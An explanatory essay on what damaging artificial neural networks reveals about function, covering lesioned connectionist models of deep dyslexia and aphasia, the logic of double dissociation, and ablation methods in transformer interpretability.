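# What lesioned models of aphasia, dyslexia and schizophrenia teach about inferring function from damage

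## What is a lesion experiment on a neural network?

In a lesion experiment on an artificial neural network, a researcher deliberately damages part of a network that has learned a task and records what it can no longer do. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, whose connections grow stronger or weaker as it learns from examples. Researchers began damaging such networks in the late 1970s to find out whether they would fail in the same ways as people with brain damage. Over the following decades they built models of aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage), acquired dyslexia (the loss of reading in people who used to read normally) and schizophrenia.

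Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained AI systems arrive at their outputs, now do much the same to large language models. They call it ablation, which means switching off or replacing a part of a trained model to see what changes. "Lesion" remains the usual word for damage in models of patients. The operation and the reasoning are nearly identical in both fields. If damage to a part takes away an ability, the part presumably contributed to that ability. Researchers usually want to know whether the ability was that part's function, which is a stronger claim and much harder to establish.

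### The argument from damage

A lesion argument begins with damage to part of a system, caused by accident or disease in a patient and by the experimenter in a network. A researcher then measures performance on several tasks, noting where it has declined and where it has not, and attributes the lost abilities to the damaged part.

The French surgeon Paul Broca made the most famous early inference about function from brain damage. Broca (1861), in *Loss of Speech, Chronic Softening and Partial Destruction*, described a man of fifty-one who for twenty-one years had been able to pronounce only one syllable, "tan", which he usually said twice. His tongue and face were not paralysed, he understood almost everything he was told, and he could give numbers by opening and closing his fingers. At the autopsy, Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left frontal lobe. By the time the man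 died, the damage had spread well beyond one spot, his right side was paralysed and his intelligence had declined, so Broca had to reconstruct the order of events. He argued that the softening had begun in the middle of the left frontal lobe, and that for about eleven years the man had lost only his speech.

In a longer paper of the same year, Broca stated the principle behind the diagnosis: "a faculty that can perish alone", leaving its neighbours unaltered, must be independent of them. This is a claim about how the mind divides up. Broca was more cautious about the separate question of where in the brain the faculty sits. He noted that if later autopsies showed the damage could be in any convolution, the faculty of speech would have no fixed seat.

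Neurologists such as Carl Wernicke and Ludwig Lichtheim later drew diagrams of the language system, with boxes for its components and arrows for the routes between them. According to *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (Caramazza and Coltheart, 2006), these drawings are recognisable as simplified versions of today's diagrams, but the attempt to find the boxes in the brain failed. That failure and the rise of behaviourism ended most such work for the first half of the twentieth century.

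### Single and double dissociation

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber considered the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell visual patterns apart. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs his argument that, even if the same patients could still tell objects apart by touch, it would not follow that the temporal lobes are specifically visual, because vision might be more vulnerable to temporal damage than touch is.

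Karl Lashley's earlier experiments on rats supported Teuber's worry. Lashley found that destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever the damage was, seriously disturbed a rat's memory of a complex maze, while memory of a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as half the cortex. A rat missing 30 per cent of its cortex would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one, even though Lashley's evidence suggested that no region was reserved for complex mazes.

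Teuber's solution was to look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. The table gives invented scores for two patients on two tasks that healthy people perform almost perfectly.

| | Task 1: naming pictures | Task 2: repeating spoken words |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 94% | 38% |
| Patient B | 41% | 93% |

Patient A alone shows a single dissociation, which means damage that impairs one task much more than another. This could happen simply because repeating words is harder than naming, so any moderate damage would affect it first. Patient B, who repeats words well but fails at naming, is hard to explain this way. Together, A and B form a double dissociation, in which one case of damage mainly impairs task 1 and the other mainly impairs task 2. In a network experiment, a researcher can use two differently lesioned copies of the same network in place of the two patients.

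An association, in which one patient loses both abilities, is weaker evidence than either kind of dissociation, because the two abilities may depend on separate components that lie side by side in the brain, where a single stroke can destroy both.

The best-known early double dissociation concerns memory. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, the patient HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order, a normal result on a standard test of short-term memory. The dominant theory in the 1960s could explain this. It held that information passes through a short-term store on its way to long-term memory, so HM could have lost just the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied KF, a man with a severe head injury. Given two digits, KF could recall only the first, yet he learned and retained new pairs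 of words normally. Davies recounts that Shallice's first reaction on hearing of the case was that it was theoretically impossible, as it was under the dominant theory. Psychologists moved towards models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the store for spoken digits.

This approach became known as cognitive neuropsychology, and its practitioners changed Teuber's argument in one respect. Teuber required the two patients to have damage in different places because he wanted to know where functions lie in the brain. Cognitive neuropsychologists wanted to know what components the mind has, so their definition of double dissociation omits the site of the damage. They called these components modules, generally meaning only somewhat independent parts that an injury could in principle damage separately. Teuber had called double dissociation conclusive proof of separate functions. Few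 later writers went that far, and Davies treats inferring separate modules from a double dissociation as an inference to the best available explanation, which a better explanation can overturn.

### What the argument assumes

An injured person's behavior doesn't directly show which component is missing, so inferring function from damage requires premises about what injury does. The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza spelled them out in two papers, *The logic of neuropsychological research and the problem of patient classification* (1984) and *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986). He assumed that the mind has components and that local damage can impair one while sparing others, and he added two premises that matter a good deal for networks.

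One premise is universality, which holds that all normal minds share the same architecture. People may differ in how well a component works, but not in which components they have. Without this premise, findings from patients such as HM and KF would apply only to those patients. Caramazza and Coltheart point out that if a system has n components and m pathways between them, and injury can impair each independently, there are 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possible patterns of damage. A total of twenty components and pathways gives more than a million patterns. Researchers will therefore almost never see the same pattern twice, and they can combine findings from different patients only if those patients had the same system before the damage.

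The other premise is transparency, which holds that a patient's mind is the normal mind with a local change. Max Coltheart later gave the idea a clearer name, subtractivity, in *Assumptions and methods in cognitive neuropsychology* (2001). On this premise, an injury can weaken or remove components and the routes between them, but it never creates new ones. If that holds, we can infer the missing component from the deficit, because everything else works as it did before. Caramazza recognised that if the surviving components reorganised after an injury, the patient's behaviour would be "irrelevant for the understanding of normal cognition".

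Subtractivity assumes that damage adds no new components to the mind, but it allows a patient to get round a difficulty by using intact abilities in a new way. It is also compatible with some changes in the brain. For instance, after damage to a region on the left side that normally responds to written words, brain scans often show more activity in the matching region on the right. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, point out that the same function may have moved, or that the patient may be relying on a weaker existing route. Both explanations are consistent with subtractivity because neither involves a new component.

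They also report that practitioners tend to be pragmatic about the assumptions and take the success of the research as the best evidence for them. This is a fair defence where other methods have confirmed the conclusions drawn from patients, but it helps little where lesion data are the only evidence.

### Small networks and how to damage them

The networks in models of patients are small enough to describe completely. Each unit holds a number, its activity. Each connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit's activity pushes the other's up or down. To find the activity of unit i, the program multiplies the activity aⱼ of each unit feeding into it by the weight wᵢⱼ of the connection, adds up the products together with a constant bᵢ called the bias, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function σ that squeezes any number into the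 range from 0 to 1:

aᵢ = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ)

Suppose a unit with a bias of −0.5 receives activity 1 through a weight of 2 and activity 0.5 through a weight of −1. The sum is 1, and the unit's activity is about 0.73. Cutting the first connection is a small lesion, which lowers the sum to −1 and the activity to about 0.27. Whether this changes what the network does depends on all the units further along.

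Units are arranged in layers. In a model of reading aloud, an input layer might represent the letters of a word and an output layer its sounds. Training, rather than the modeler, determines the patterns in the hidden layer between them. The program presents a word, measures the error E between the network's output and the correct pronunciation, and changes each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error, Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times over the whole vocabulary.

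All the words share one set of weights, so training the network on one word can change its performance on others. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, tracked a partly trained reading model's error on the word "tint" while training it further on other words. Practice on "dint" made "tint" better, practice on "pint", with its different vowel, made it worse, and practice on "comb" had little effect. Because the words share weights, a lesion anywhere in the hidden layer is likely to disturb many words a little, some more than others.

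Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, surveyed the models in this literature and found five ways of doing the damage:

- Cutting connections: set a random share of the weights to zero.
- Removing units: set all the outgoing weights of a random share of units to zero.
- Noise on weights: add a random amount, usually small, to every weight.
- Noise on activity: add random amounts to the units' activity and leave the weights alone.
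- Scaling weights: multiply every weight by the same factor between 0 and 1.

Each method has a single setting for severity, such as the share of connections to cut. All the methods except scaling involve chance, so two lesions of equal severity can hit different connections and produce different deficits. Researchers therefore have to damage the same trained network many times and average the results, which neurologists can't do with a patient. Bullinaria suggests matching the damage to the disease, by removing a cluster of neighbouring units or connections for a stroke, and by weakening the whole network or adding noise to it for a condition such as Alzheimer's disease. Researchers disagree about whether the choice of method changes the conclusions.

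In the procedure Guest and colleagues describe, researchers train a network on a simplified version of a human task, damage it, examine its errors, and draw conclusions for the theory of the normal ability. Such work on aphasia and dyslexia is usually called connectionist neuropsychology, after "connectionist", the psychologists' term for these small networks. Similar work on schizophrenia uses the same method but usually falls under computational psychiatry.

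A neuropsychologist infers from a patient's deficit which component is missing, whereas a modeller already knows what is missing and checks whether the resulting errors resemble a patient's. Caramazza and Coltheart count a resemblance as further support for the theory built into the model. The strength of that support depends on whether a network with a different design, or different damage, would have produced the same errors.

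### Transformers and ablation

Like Broca, interpretability researchers infer a part's function from the deficit, but they study systems that are built differently. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of treating these lists as a channel, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole model. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

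The two main kinds of component are attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance, to the stream. In "Mary dropped the glass because she", a head might carry information about Mary to the position of "she". A feed-forward layer is a small network much like the ones above, with its own hidden units, and it works at each position separately. A typical layer of the model has many attention heads followed by one feed-forward layer, and a large model stacks dozens of such layers.

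Because each head simply adds its output to the stream, a researcher can take one head's contribution out without touching any other head's weights. But something has to go in its place, and there are three common choices:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the part's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the part produced on a different input.

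Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe such operations as interventions on a causal model. The simplest kind fixes a part to a constant. If the fixed value comes from a run on another input, they call it an interchange intervention. They stress that researchers can measure and set every variable in a trained network exactly, which is an advantage over studying brains, weather or economies.

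An ablation measures different things depending on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know what one head contributes. Zero ablation removes everything the head supplies, including anything it supplies on every sentence. For resample ablation, the researcher could run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save that head's output, and insert it into the run on France. If "Paris" becomes less likely, the head was carrying something that differs between the two sentences. This test would miss a head that only signals that the sentence is about capitals, because its output would be the same in both.

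## Why does a damaged reading network make a dyslexic patient's errors?

Deep dyslexia is a form of acquired dyslexia best known for semantic errors, in which a patient reads a printed word as a different word with a related meaning, such as "ocean" for RIVER. John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described the first patient, GR, in 1966, and by the late 1980s neuropsychologists had reported more than thirty. Nearly all of these patients also make visual errors, saying a word that looks like the printed one but has an unrelated meaning. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, cite a patient who read SCANDAL as "sandals" and BADGE as "bandage".

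The standard theory of reading aloud has two routes from print to speech. One converts spelling into sound, and the other goes from the printed word to its meaning and then to a sound. Deep dyslexic patients cannot read invented words aloud, so they have presumably lost the spelling-to-sound route and depend on meaning. This loss can explain semantic errors, such as reading RIVER as "ocean", because the patient no longer has the sound of the printed word to rule out the mistake. It doesn't explain visual errors, in which the patient confuses words that look alike. In a diagram of boxes and arrows, visual errors arise early, when the reader identifies the word, and semantic errors arise later. A patient who makes both would need two injuries, and the diagram doesn't explain why people with the later injury nearly always have the earlier one too.

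As with any association, the two sites might be damaged together only because they are neighbours in the brain, but then some patients should have one injury without the other. Proximity also does little to explain errors that combine visual and semantic influences. Patients read SHIRT as "skirt", and in two patients these mixed errors were more common than two independent faults would produce. GR read SYMPATHY as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". Some researchers suggested instead that deep dyslexic patients read with the undamaged right hemisphere, though one patient with many of the symptoms lost the ability to read after a second stroke in the left hemisphere. Even if the suggestion is right for some patients, it mainly concerns where in the brain they read and doesn't explain how the errors arise.

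### A network that maps letters to meanings

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an Attractor Network*, showed that a single injury could cause both visual and semantic errors. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had already trained a small network to associate 20 three-letter words with patterns of meaning. When they removed single intermediate units, 1.4 per cent of the responses were wrong. More than half of the wrong responses were the exact meaning of another word, and these words resembled the correct one, in spelling or meaning, more than chance would predict. Shallice had seen the same pattern in KF, a patient with deep dyslexia whose short-term memory he had studied with Warrington.

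The new network's task was to produce the meaning of a printed word. As Plaut and Shallice describe it, the vocabulary was 40 words of three or four letters, eight each for indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. Each of the 28 letter units represented one letter in one position, so for CAT the program switched on the units for C in first place, A in second and T in third. The meaning of a word was a pattern over 68 other units, each representing a feature such as "has legs", "made of wood" or "found on farms". Words had about 15 of these features on average.

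Hinton and Shallice chose the features by hand, and Plaut and Shallice concede that human word meanings are probably not built from units like "found on farms". The model required only that words in the same category share features and that a word's spelling give no clue to its meaning. The second requirement held quite well. If spelling and meaning were unrelated, about 6.5 per cent of word pairs would be similar in both, and the actual figure was 6.2 per cent.

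In the direct pathway, the letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed the meaning units. Hinton and Shallice then added a loop, in which the meaning units fed 60 "clean-up" units that sent connections back to the meaning units. They also linked some closely related features directly to each other. The clean-up units let combinations of features influence other features. For example, in this vocabulary of features, something both green and found in woods is alive, although neither feature alone implies it, and a clean-up unit can respond to the combination. To keep the network small, Hinton and Shallice included only a random quarter of the possible connections between layers, which gave it about 3,300 connections in total.

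Because of the loop, the activity of the meaning units changes over time. In training, the program set the letter units to represent a word, set all the other units to 0.2, and recalculated every unit's activity seven times. It counted only the error over the last three rounds. After about 1,000 passes through the vocabulary, every meaning unit came within 0.1 of its correct value for every word.

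A damaged network rarely produces any word's exact meaning, so Hinton and Shallice needed a rule for deciding which word, if any, counted as its response. They compared the damaged pattern x with the correct meaning y of each word, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

similarity = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σᵢ xᵢ² · √Σᵢ yᵢ²)

The similarity is 1 when the two patterns are proportional to each other and 0 when they have no active features in common. The best-matching word counted as the response if its similarity was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than that of any other word. Otherwise the trial counted as an omission, like a patient saying "I don't know". Suppose the damaged network responds to CAT with a pattern whose similarity is 0.88 to the meaning of COT and 0.79 to the meaning of CAT. The response is then "cot". If the similarities were 0.88 and 0.85, the gap would be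 too small and the trial would count as an omission.

Hinton and Shallice classified errors roughly as clinicians do. An error was visual if it shared at least one letter with the printed word, and semantic if it belonged to the same category. For CAT, "cot" is a visual error, "dog" is a semantic one, "rat" is both, and "mug" is neither. The visual criterion is lax, since researchers usually require a patient's error to share half its letters with the printed word.

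### How CAT becomes "cot", "dog" or "rat"

CAT and COT differ in one letter, so they switch on nearly the same letter units, and the direct pathway tends to produce similar first patterns of meaning for them. The final patterns have to be very different, and it is hard to train a network to produce such different outputs from such similar inputs. The clean-up loop can help by turning the similar first patterns into the different final ones.

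Each possible pattern over the 68 meaning units is a point in a space with 68 dimensions, and the point moves as the units influence one another. Training shapes the weights so that each familiar meaning becomes an attractor, a stable pattern that the network settles into from similar patterns. The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its basin of attraction, just as a river's basin is the land that drains into it. The direct pathway therefore doesn't have to separate CAT from COT completely. Their first patterns can be close together as long as they fall in different basins, because the loop then moves each one to its own attractor.

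When a lesion cuts some connections within the clean-up loop, the direct pathway still produces its usual first pattern for CAT, but the boundaries between basins shift. The pattern may now lie in the basin for COT, in which case the network settles on "cot". Surprisingly, then, damage to the processing of meaning can cause an error that looks like a failure to see the word properly.

A lesion between the letter units and the intermediate units disturbs the first pattern but does not change the basins. The disturbed pattern might cross the nearby boundary into the basin for COT. It might instead land in the basin for DOG or RAT, whose attractors are also close to CAT's because the words share many features. The intact clean-up units would then turn a slightly wrong pattern for CAT into a well-formed "dog" or "rat". The error "rat" is more likely because RAT resembles CAT in both spelling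 and meaning.

### What the lesions did

Hinton and Shallice damaged each part of the network at several severities, with ten random lesions of each type, and tested all 40 words each time. Lesions at every site produced visual, semantic and mixed errors more often than expected by chance, except in the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, where damage also did the least harm.

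A network that picked its wrong answers at random would still make plenty of visual errors, because many of the 40 words share a letter. The damaged network's errors should therefore be compared with the mix expected by chance. The table shows this mix alongside results from a network in the 1993 study that closely resembled the original. The figures are averages over lesions that left between 15 and 85 per cent of words correct.

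| Connections damaged | Wrong word given, % of trials | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate | 7.3 | 46.7% | 14.9% | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Intermediate to meaning | 3.7 | 29.8% | 16.8% | 36.5% | 16.8% |
| Clean-up to meaning | 0.3 | 0% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Random answers | – | 29.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 52.2% |

Random answers would give about one semantic error for every four or five unrelated ones. Damage near the letters produced nearly four semantic errors for every five unrelated ones, and damage closer to meaning produced more than two for every one. Visual errors were also well above chance at both sites, although their share fell as the damage moved towards meaning. Lesions within the clean-up loop are an apparent exception because they caused no purely visual errors, but they caused so few errors of any kind that their percentages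 are based on only about fourteen responses.

Mixed errors need a separate test, because some purely visual errors will happen to be related in meaning, and vice versa. If the two influences worked independently, V visual errors and S semantic errors should come with about

M = V · s/(1 − s) + S · v/(1 − v)

mixed ones, where v and s are the chances that two random words look alike (0.36) and belong to the same category (0.18). With 100 visual errors and 50 semantic ones, that would be about 50 mixed errors. The 1991 network exceeded this estimate at all but one site, as KF had. When Plaut and Shallice tried other designs, however, the excess disappeared in two of them. It was a consequence of particular designs, and so a poorer guide to human reading than the simpler finding that the errors occur together.

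The omissions also contained information about meaning. When Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network got 40 per cent of the words right and gave no response to the rest. Yet on 91.7 per cent of these omissions, the pattern of meaning was closer to the centre of the correct category than to that of any other category, compared with 20 per cent by chance. On 87.5 per cent, it was closer to the correct word than to any other word in the category, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. A test that recorded only spoken answers would have missed this. The effect was weaker when the damage was closer to the input: with 30 per cent of the connections from the letters cut, the two figures were 48.3 and 49.0 per cent.

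Similarly, patients can recognise a string of letters as a real word without being able to read it. One patient, DE, could read only 38 per cent of small grammatical words, but was nearly perfect at telling words like WITH from invented ones like WETH. Hinton and Shallice tried to reproduce this by counting a letter string as a word whenever the pattern it produced came reasonably close to a known meaning, but failed. After one lesion, the network accepted 67 per cent of real words and 64 per cent of the more unusual invented ones. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice used a different network and tested how well it could reproduce the spelling it had received. By this test, it distinguished real words from invented ones about as well as DE. They accept that the task was too loosely defined for this to be an adequate account. The result also deserves less credit than a match at the first attempt, because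 it came only after the definition of success had been changed.

The networks also gave far fewer wrong words than patients do. In the design closest to the original, cutting 30 per cent of the connections from the letter units left 21.9 per cent of words correct and produced a wrong word on 11.8 per cent of trials. Wrong words made up about 15 per cent of its failures, and the rest were omissions. In seven patients, the median share of failures that were wrong words was 59 per cent. Plaut and Shallice reply that the absolute rate depends heavily on choices made for convenience, such as the response criteria and the tiny vocabulary. That seems fair, but it means the model's support comes from the mix of errors, since the number of errors doesn't match the patients'.

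### Which features of the network matter?

The 1991 explanation rested on essentially one network, and any of its many arbitrary details might have produced the result. Hinton and Shallice had attributed the result to attractors without showing that a network lacking them would behave differently. So David Plaut and Shallice changed the main design choices in turn.

They first varied the layout, lesioning a replica of the original network and five alternatives. One alternative connected every unit in a layer to every unit in the next, with fewer units to compensate. Another had no separate clean-up units, and its intermediate units received feedback from the meaning units instead. All six networks produced the familiar mix of errors, except at a few sites where damage caused hardly any wrong words.

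In one of these exceptions, Plaut and Shallice moved the clean-up units to an earlier stage, so that the attractors formed before the meaning units. When they damaged the connections beyond that stage, the network got some words right but almost never gave a wrong one. Nothing later in the network could pull a distorted pattern into a familiar meaning, so it gave no response instead. In the original layout, with clean-up afterwards, damage to the corresponding connections left more words correct but also produced more wrong words. Clean-up can therefore turn a damaged pattern into either the right word or a wrong one.

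Next they changed how the network learned. The usual procedure, back-propagation, is implausible as a description of the brain, because a straightforward version would need error signals to travel backwards along nerve fibres. Plaut and Shallice built a deterministic Boltzmann machine, a network whose connections all work in both directions and which learns by comparing two states. In one state the program fixes only the input and lets the other units settle. In the other it fixes both the input and the correct output. The weight between units i and j then changes in proportion to

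(aᵢaⱼ)correct − (aᵢaⱼ)free

so units that should be active together become more strongly connected. Lesions throughout this network gave the same mix of errors, and those on the input side gave four to eight times as many wrong words as in the back-propagation network.

Another worry was that the response criteria, which were outside the network, might have produced the error pattern by themselves. Plaut and Shallice replaced them with a second network that turned meanings into speech sounds and had its own clean-up units. Damage at almost any point between print and sound still caused both kinds of error. Only lesions to the clean-up loop for sounds, the last set of attractors, again produced almost no wrong words.

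Adding speech also offered an explanation for errors like reading SYMPATHY as "orchestra", which researchers had generally attributed to two separate lesions. When only its input side was damaged, the network read BOG as "rat". The damaged network produced a pattern of meaning closest to that of DOG, which looks like BOG. Because the pattern was slightly off, the undamaged speech network settled on the sound of a related word. Of 97 responses that seemed unrelated to the printed word, 12 arose this way. Only 4 involved a confusion of meaning followed by one of spelling or sound, an order that is also rarer in patients. Plaut and Shallice had not designed the model to produce these errors, so they are better evidence than a symptom it was built to imitate.

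The pattern did disappear when Plaut and Shallice trained a Boltzmann machine in which each of the 40 intermediate units responded to exactly one word. In the networks described so far, each word was a pattern spread over many units, and each unit took part in many words. Damage to the new network produced many wrong words, but most were unrelated to the printed one. Semantic errors were only slightly above chance, and a fifth of them were "mug" for CAN. This is evidence, which Plaut and Shallice call only suggestive, that representing words as overlapping patterns matters. One failed attempt can't show that every network with a unit per word would fail.

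They ended up with four properties that seemed to produce the main symptoms of deep dyslexia:

- Spelling and meaning are patterns over separate groups of units. Similar words have similar patterns within each group, but similarity in spelling doesn't predict similarity in meaning.
- The network learns its weights by gradually reducing its errors.
- Attractors help turn spelling into meaning, and the lesion leaves them largely intact.
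- Concrete words have richer meanings than abstract words, with more features.

The last of these properties concerns a different symptom, which is that most patients read concrete words better than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice (1991) had reproduced this advantage in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* by giving abstract words fewer features. The error pattern depends on the other three properties. Plaut and Shallice do not claim that any of the four is strictly necessary. Their experiments show that systems with these properties produce the symptoms, but a differently built system might produce them too. They still think it plausible that people develop deep dyslexia because human reading has the same properties.

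Some support for this comes from people without brain damage. *Attractor Dynamics in Word Recognition* (2000), which compared healthy readers, patients and a network, reports that healthy people make both semantic and visual errors when they try to recognise the meaning of degraded words. An attractor network made the same combination of errors when its input was degraded and when it was lesioned. If attractors cause the errors in both cases, they are probably part of normal reading, and the patients' errors need not come from a new strategy adopted after the injury.

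### Patients who make no visual errors

The model predicts that damage within the system for meaning, or at a later stage, will produce both semantic and visual errors in reading. Three patients described by Caramazza, Argye Hillis and their colleagues don't fit this prediction, because they made semantic errors but no purely visual ones. KE made semantic errors in every task with words, which suggests damage within the system for meaning. The damage in RGB and HW seems to lie at a later stage, since they made semantic errors only when they had to speak.

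Plaut and Shallice offer two explanations. The patients might have noticed their visual errors and suppressed them. RGB and HW often defined words they couldn't say, so they evidently knew what the words meant and could have rejected responses with the wrong meaning. KE saw many words from the same few categories, and might have learned to reject answers from outside them. But Plaut and Shallice had no direct evidence that KE did this, and the theory would be hard to refute if anyone could use this explanation whenever a patient lacked the predicted errors.

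Plaut and Shallice's other explanation is that the three patients could be extreme cases, since the published results are averages, typically over twenty random lesions. This is possible, but it weakens the comparison between the averages and any single patient. Plaut and Shallice accept that neither explanation is completely satisfactory, and that the theory in its strongest form can't apply to every patient who reads by meaning alone.

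### The same symptoms from different lesions

Damage at different stages of a reading network can produce the same errors. Every stage between print and speech helps turn a word's form into a meaning and then into a sound, so damage at almost any stage exposes similarities between words that the intact network normally overcomes. This could explain why patients with deep dyslexia make similar errors even though their injuries seem to differ. Some understand spoken words much better than written ones, which suggests damage before the stage that represents meaning, while others understand written words that they can't say, which suggests damage after it. Deep dyslexia had looked theoretically unpromising because neuropsychologists usually assumed that a group of symptoms is interesting only if it comes from damage to the same component in every patient.

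Semantic errors alone therefore don't show that the system for meaning is damaged, and visual errors don't show a fault in recognising letters. A researcher who found both in these networks and inferred two lesions would have been wrong, because each network had only one.

The proportions of the errors are more informative. Within each back-propagation network, the ratio of visual to semantic errors differed between lesion sites by a factor of three to ten. Patients vary even more. KF made about fifteen times as many visual errors as semantic ones, while another patient, PW, made about four times as many semantic errors as visual ones. Tests of whether a word's meaning survives when it cannot be read aloud also help. In the network with speech, the pattern of meaning was still closest to the correct word for 46.1 per cent of such words after input lesions and 81.2 per cent after lesions within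 the system for meaning. The figure was 100 per cent after lesions to the speech network, because that damage came too late to affect meaning.

### A selective effect that disappeared

Hinton and Shallice also found an unexpected advantage for food words. When they damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still got 75 per cent of the food words right, but no more than 34 per cent of the words in any other category. The difference was statistically significant, and no other lesion site produced it. In a patient, this result would look like good evidence that knowledge of food is stored separately in the mind.

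They then trained a second network with the same design, vocabulary and training procedure but a different random seed, which sets the random starting point of training. It also learned to read all the words. When they damaged the same connections, this network showed no advantage for food.

Plaut and Shallice found the same problem in other designs. When they cut 70 per cent of these connections in the fully connected network, it still got 78 per cent of animal words right but only 3 per cent of body parts. After the same lesion, a design with extra feedback got 96 per cent of animals and 56 per cent of body parts right, and did worst on foods, at 31 per cent, and outdoor objects, at 26 per cent. Plaut and Shallice suggest that such strong dissociations may reflect idiosyncrasies in what particular networks learned, and say that understanding them would take more research.

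The results for food depended on how one network had organised itself during training, and only training another network could reveal that. Repeating the lesion would not have exposed the problem, because the results were already an average over several random lesions and so didn't depend on which connections happened to be cut. This complicates Caramazza's premise of universality, that all normal minds have the same components. The two networks had the same components and performed equally well before damage, yet the same damage produced a selective effect in only one. A neuropsychologist with a single remarkable patient can't retrain that patient from another starting point, and has to look for the same pattern in other people.

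## If a damaged network speaks like a patient with aphasia, is it built like the patient?

People with aphasia almost always have trouble finding words, and clinicians usually measure this by asking them to name pictures. A common test, the Philadelphia Naming Test, has 175 pictures, and scorers sort the wrong answers by how they relate to the right one. For a picture of a cat, the main types are:

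- semantic errors, as in deep dyslexia, such as "dog";
- formal errors, also called formal paraphasias, real words that sound similar, such as "mat";
- mixed errors, which are related in both meaning and sound, such as "rat";
- unrelated errors, such as "pen";
- neologisms, which are not words at all, such as "lat".

Many patients also give no response to some pictures. A patient's error profile is the number of responses of each type, and profiles vary greatly. Modellers have tried to reproduce these profiles by damaging networks, at first small ones designed for the purpose and more recently large language models. Even a close match may not show that the undamaged network finds words as people do, or that its lesion corresponds to the patient's injury, because lesions at different sites in the reading networks produced the same symptoms.

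### Finding a word by spreading activation

The best-known model of these errors comes from Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers*. It has three layers of units, which stand for features of meaning, words and speech sounds. Each word unit has connections to its features and its sounds, and every connection works in both directions. Hinton and Shallice had trained their network, but Dell and colleagues simply set all the connections to the same strength. The activity of unit j at time t is

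aⱼ(t) = (1 − q) aⱼ(t − 1) + p Σᵢ aᵢ(t − 1) + noise

where p is the strength of the connections, q is the share of activity that decays at each step, and the sum covers all the units connected to j. To name a cat, the program activates the features of cats, lets the activity spread for several steps and selects the most active word. It then gives that word an extra boost, lets the activity spread again and selects the most active sounds. Because of the noise, the wrong unit sometimes wins at either stage.

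Suppose CAT has ten features, each starting with an activity of 10, and DOG shares three of them. With the normal values of p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and no noise, CAT has an activity of 10 after one step and DOG has 3. At the next step, CAT passes 1 unit to each of its sounds. One step later, the two sounds that CAT shares with MAT together send about 0.2 back to MAT. This feedback is why the network can choose the word "mat" even though its meaning is unrelated to that of "cat". RAT is a particularly strong competitor because it gets activity from both the shared features and the shared sounds.

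Dell and colleagues damaged the whole network, either by weakening every connection (lowering p) or by making activity decay faster everywhere (raising q). Both lesions reduce activity, so noise affects the outcome more, but they cause different errors. If p falls to 0.02, CAT has an activity of only 2 after one step and then passes just 0.04 to each of its sounds. The layers barely influence one another, and the network often produces neologisms or unrelated words. If q rises to 0.9 instead, CAT still reaches 10 and passes 1 to each sound before its own activity drops to 2. The layers still influence one another while the activity lasts, so more of the errors are real words related to the target.

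For each of 21 patients with fluent aphasia, Dell and colleagues searched for the values of p and q that brought the model's error profile closest to the patient's. The fits were generally close. But each profile consisted of six proportions that add up to one, so the modellers were using two adjustable numbers to match only five that could vary freely.

They therefore also tested predictions about data they had not fitted. Repeating a spoken word doesn't require choosing it from its meaning, so they ran only the second stage of the model, with the values fitted to a patient's naming, to predict how well the patient would repeat words. They also reasoned that if many formal errors arise when the speaker chooses a word, these errors should tend to be nouns, like the names of the pictures. Patients' formal errors were nouns more often than expected by chance. These results are better evidence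 for the model than the fits are, because Dell and colleagues had not adjusted p and q to produce them.

### Rival lesions that fit the same patients

Foygel and Dell (2000), in *Models of Impaired Lexical Access in Speech Production*, kept the network but changed the theory of damage. They left decay at its normal rate and separately weakened the connections between meanings and words (a semantic lesion) and those between words and sounds (a phonological lesion). A semantic lesion tends to make the network select the wrong word but produce its sounds correctly. A phonological lesion tends to make it select the right word but get some of the sounds wrong, which usually results in a neologism and occasionally in another real word.

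The new model also had two adjustable numbers, and it fitted the 21 patients about as well as the old one. A patient who produced mostly neologisms had weak connections throughout the network in the old model, but a fault between words and sounds in the new one. A patient whose errors were mostly real words had fast decay in the old model, but a fault between meanings and words in the new one. The naming profiles therefore could not show whether brain damage affects the whole naming system or one part of it, which is the sort of question that lesion studies are supposed to answer.

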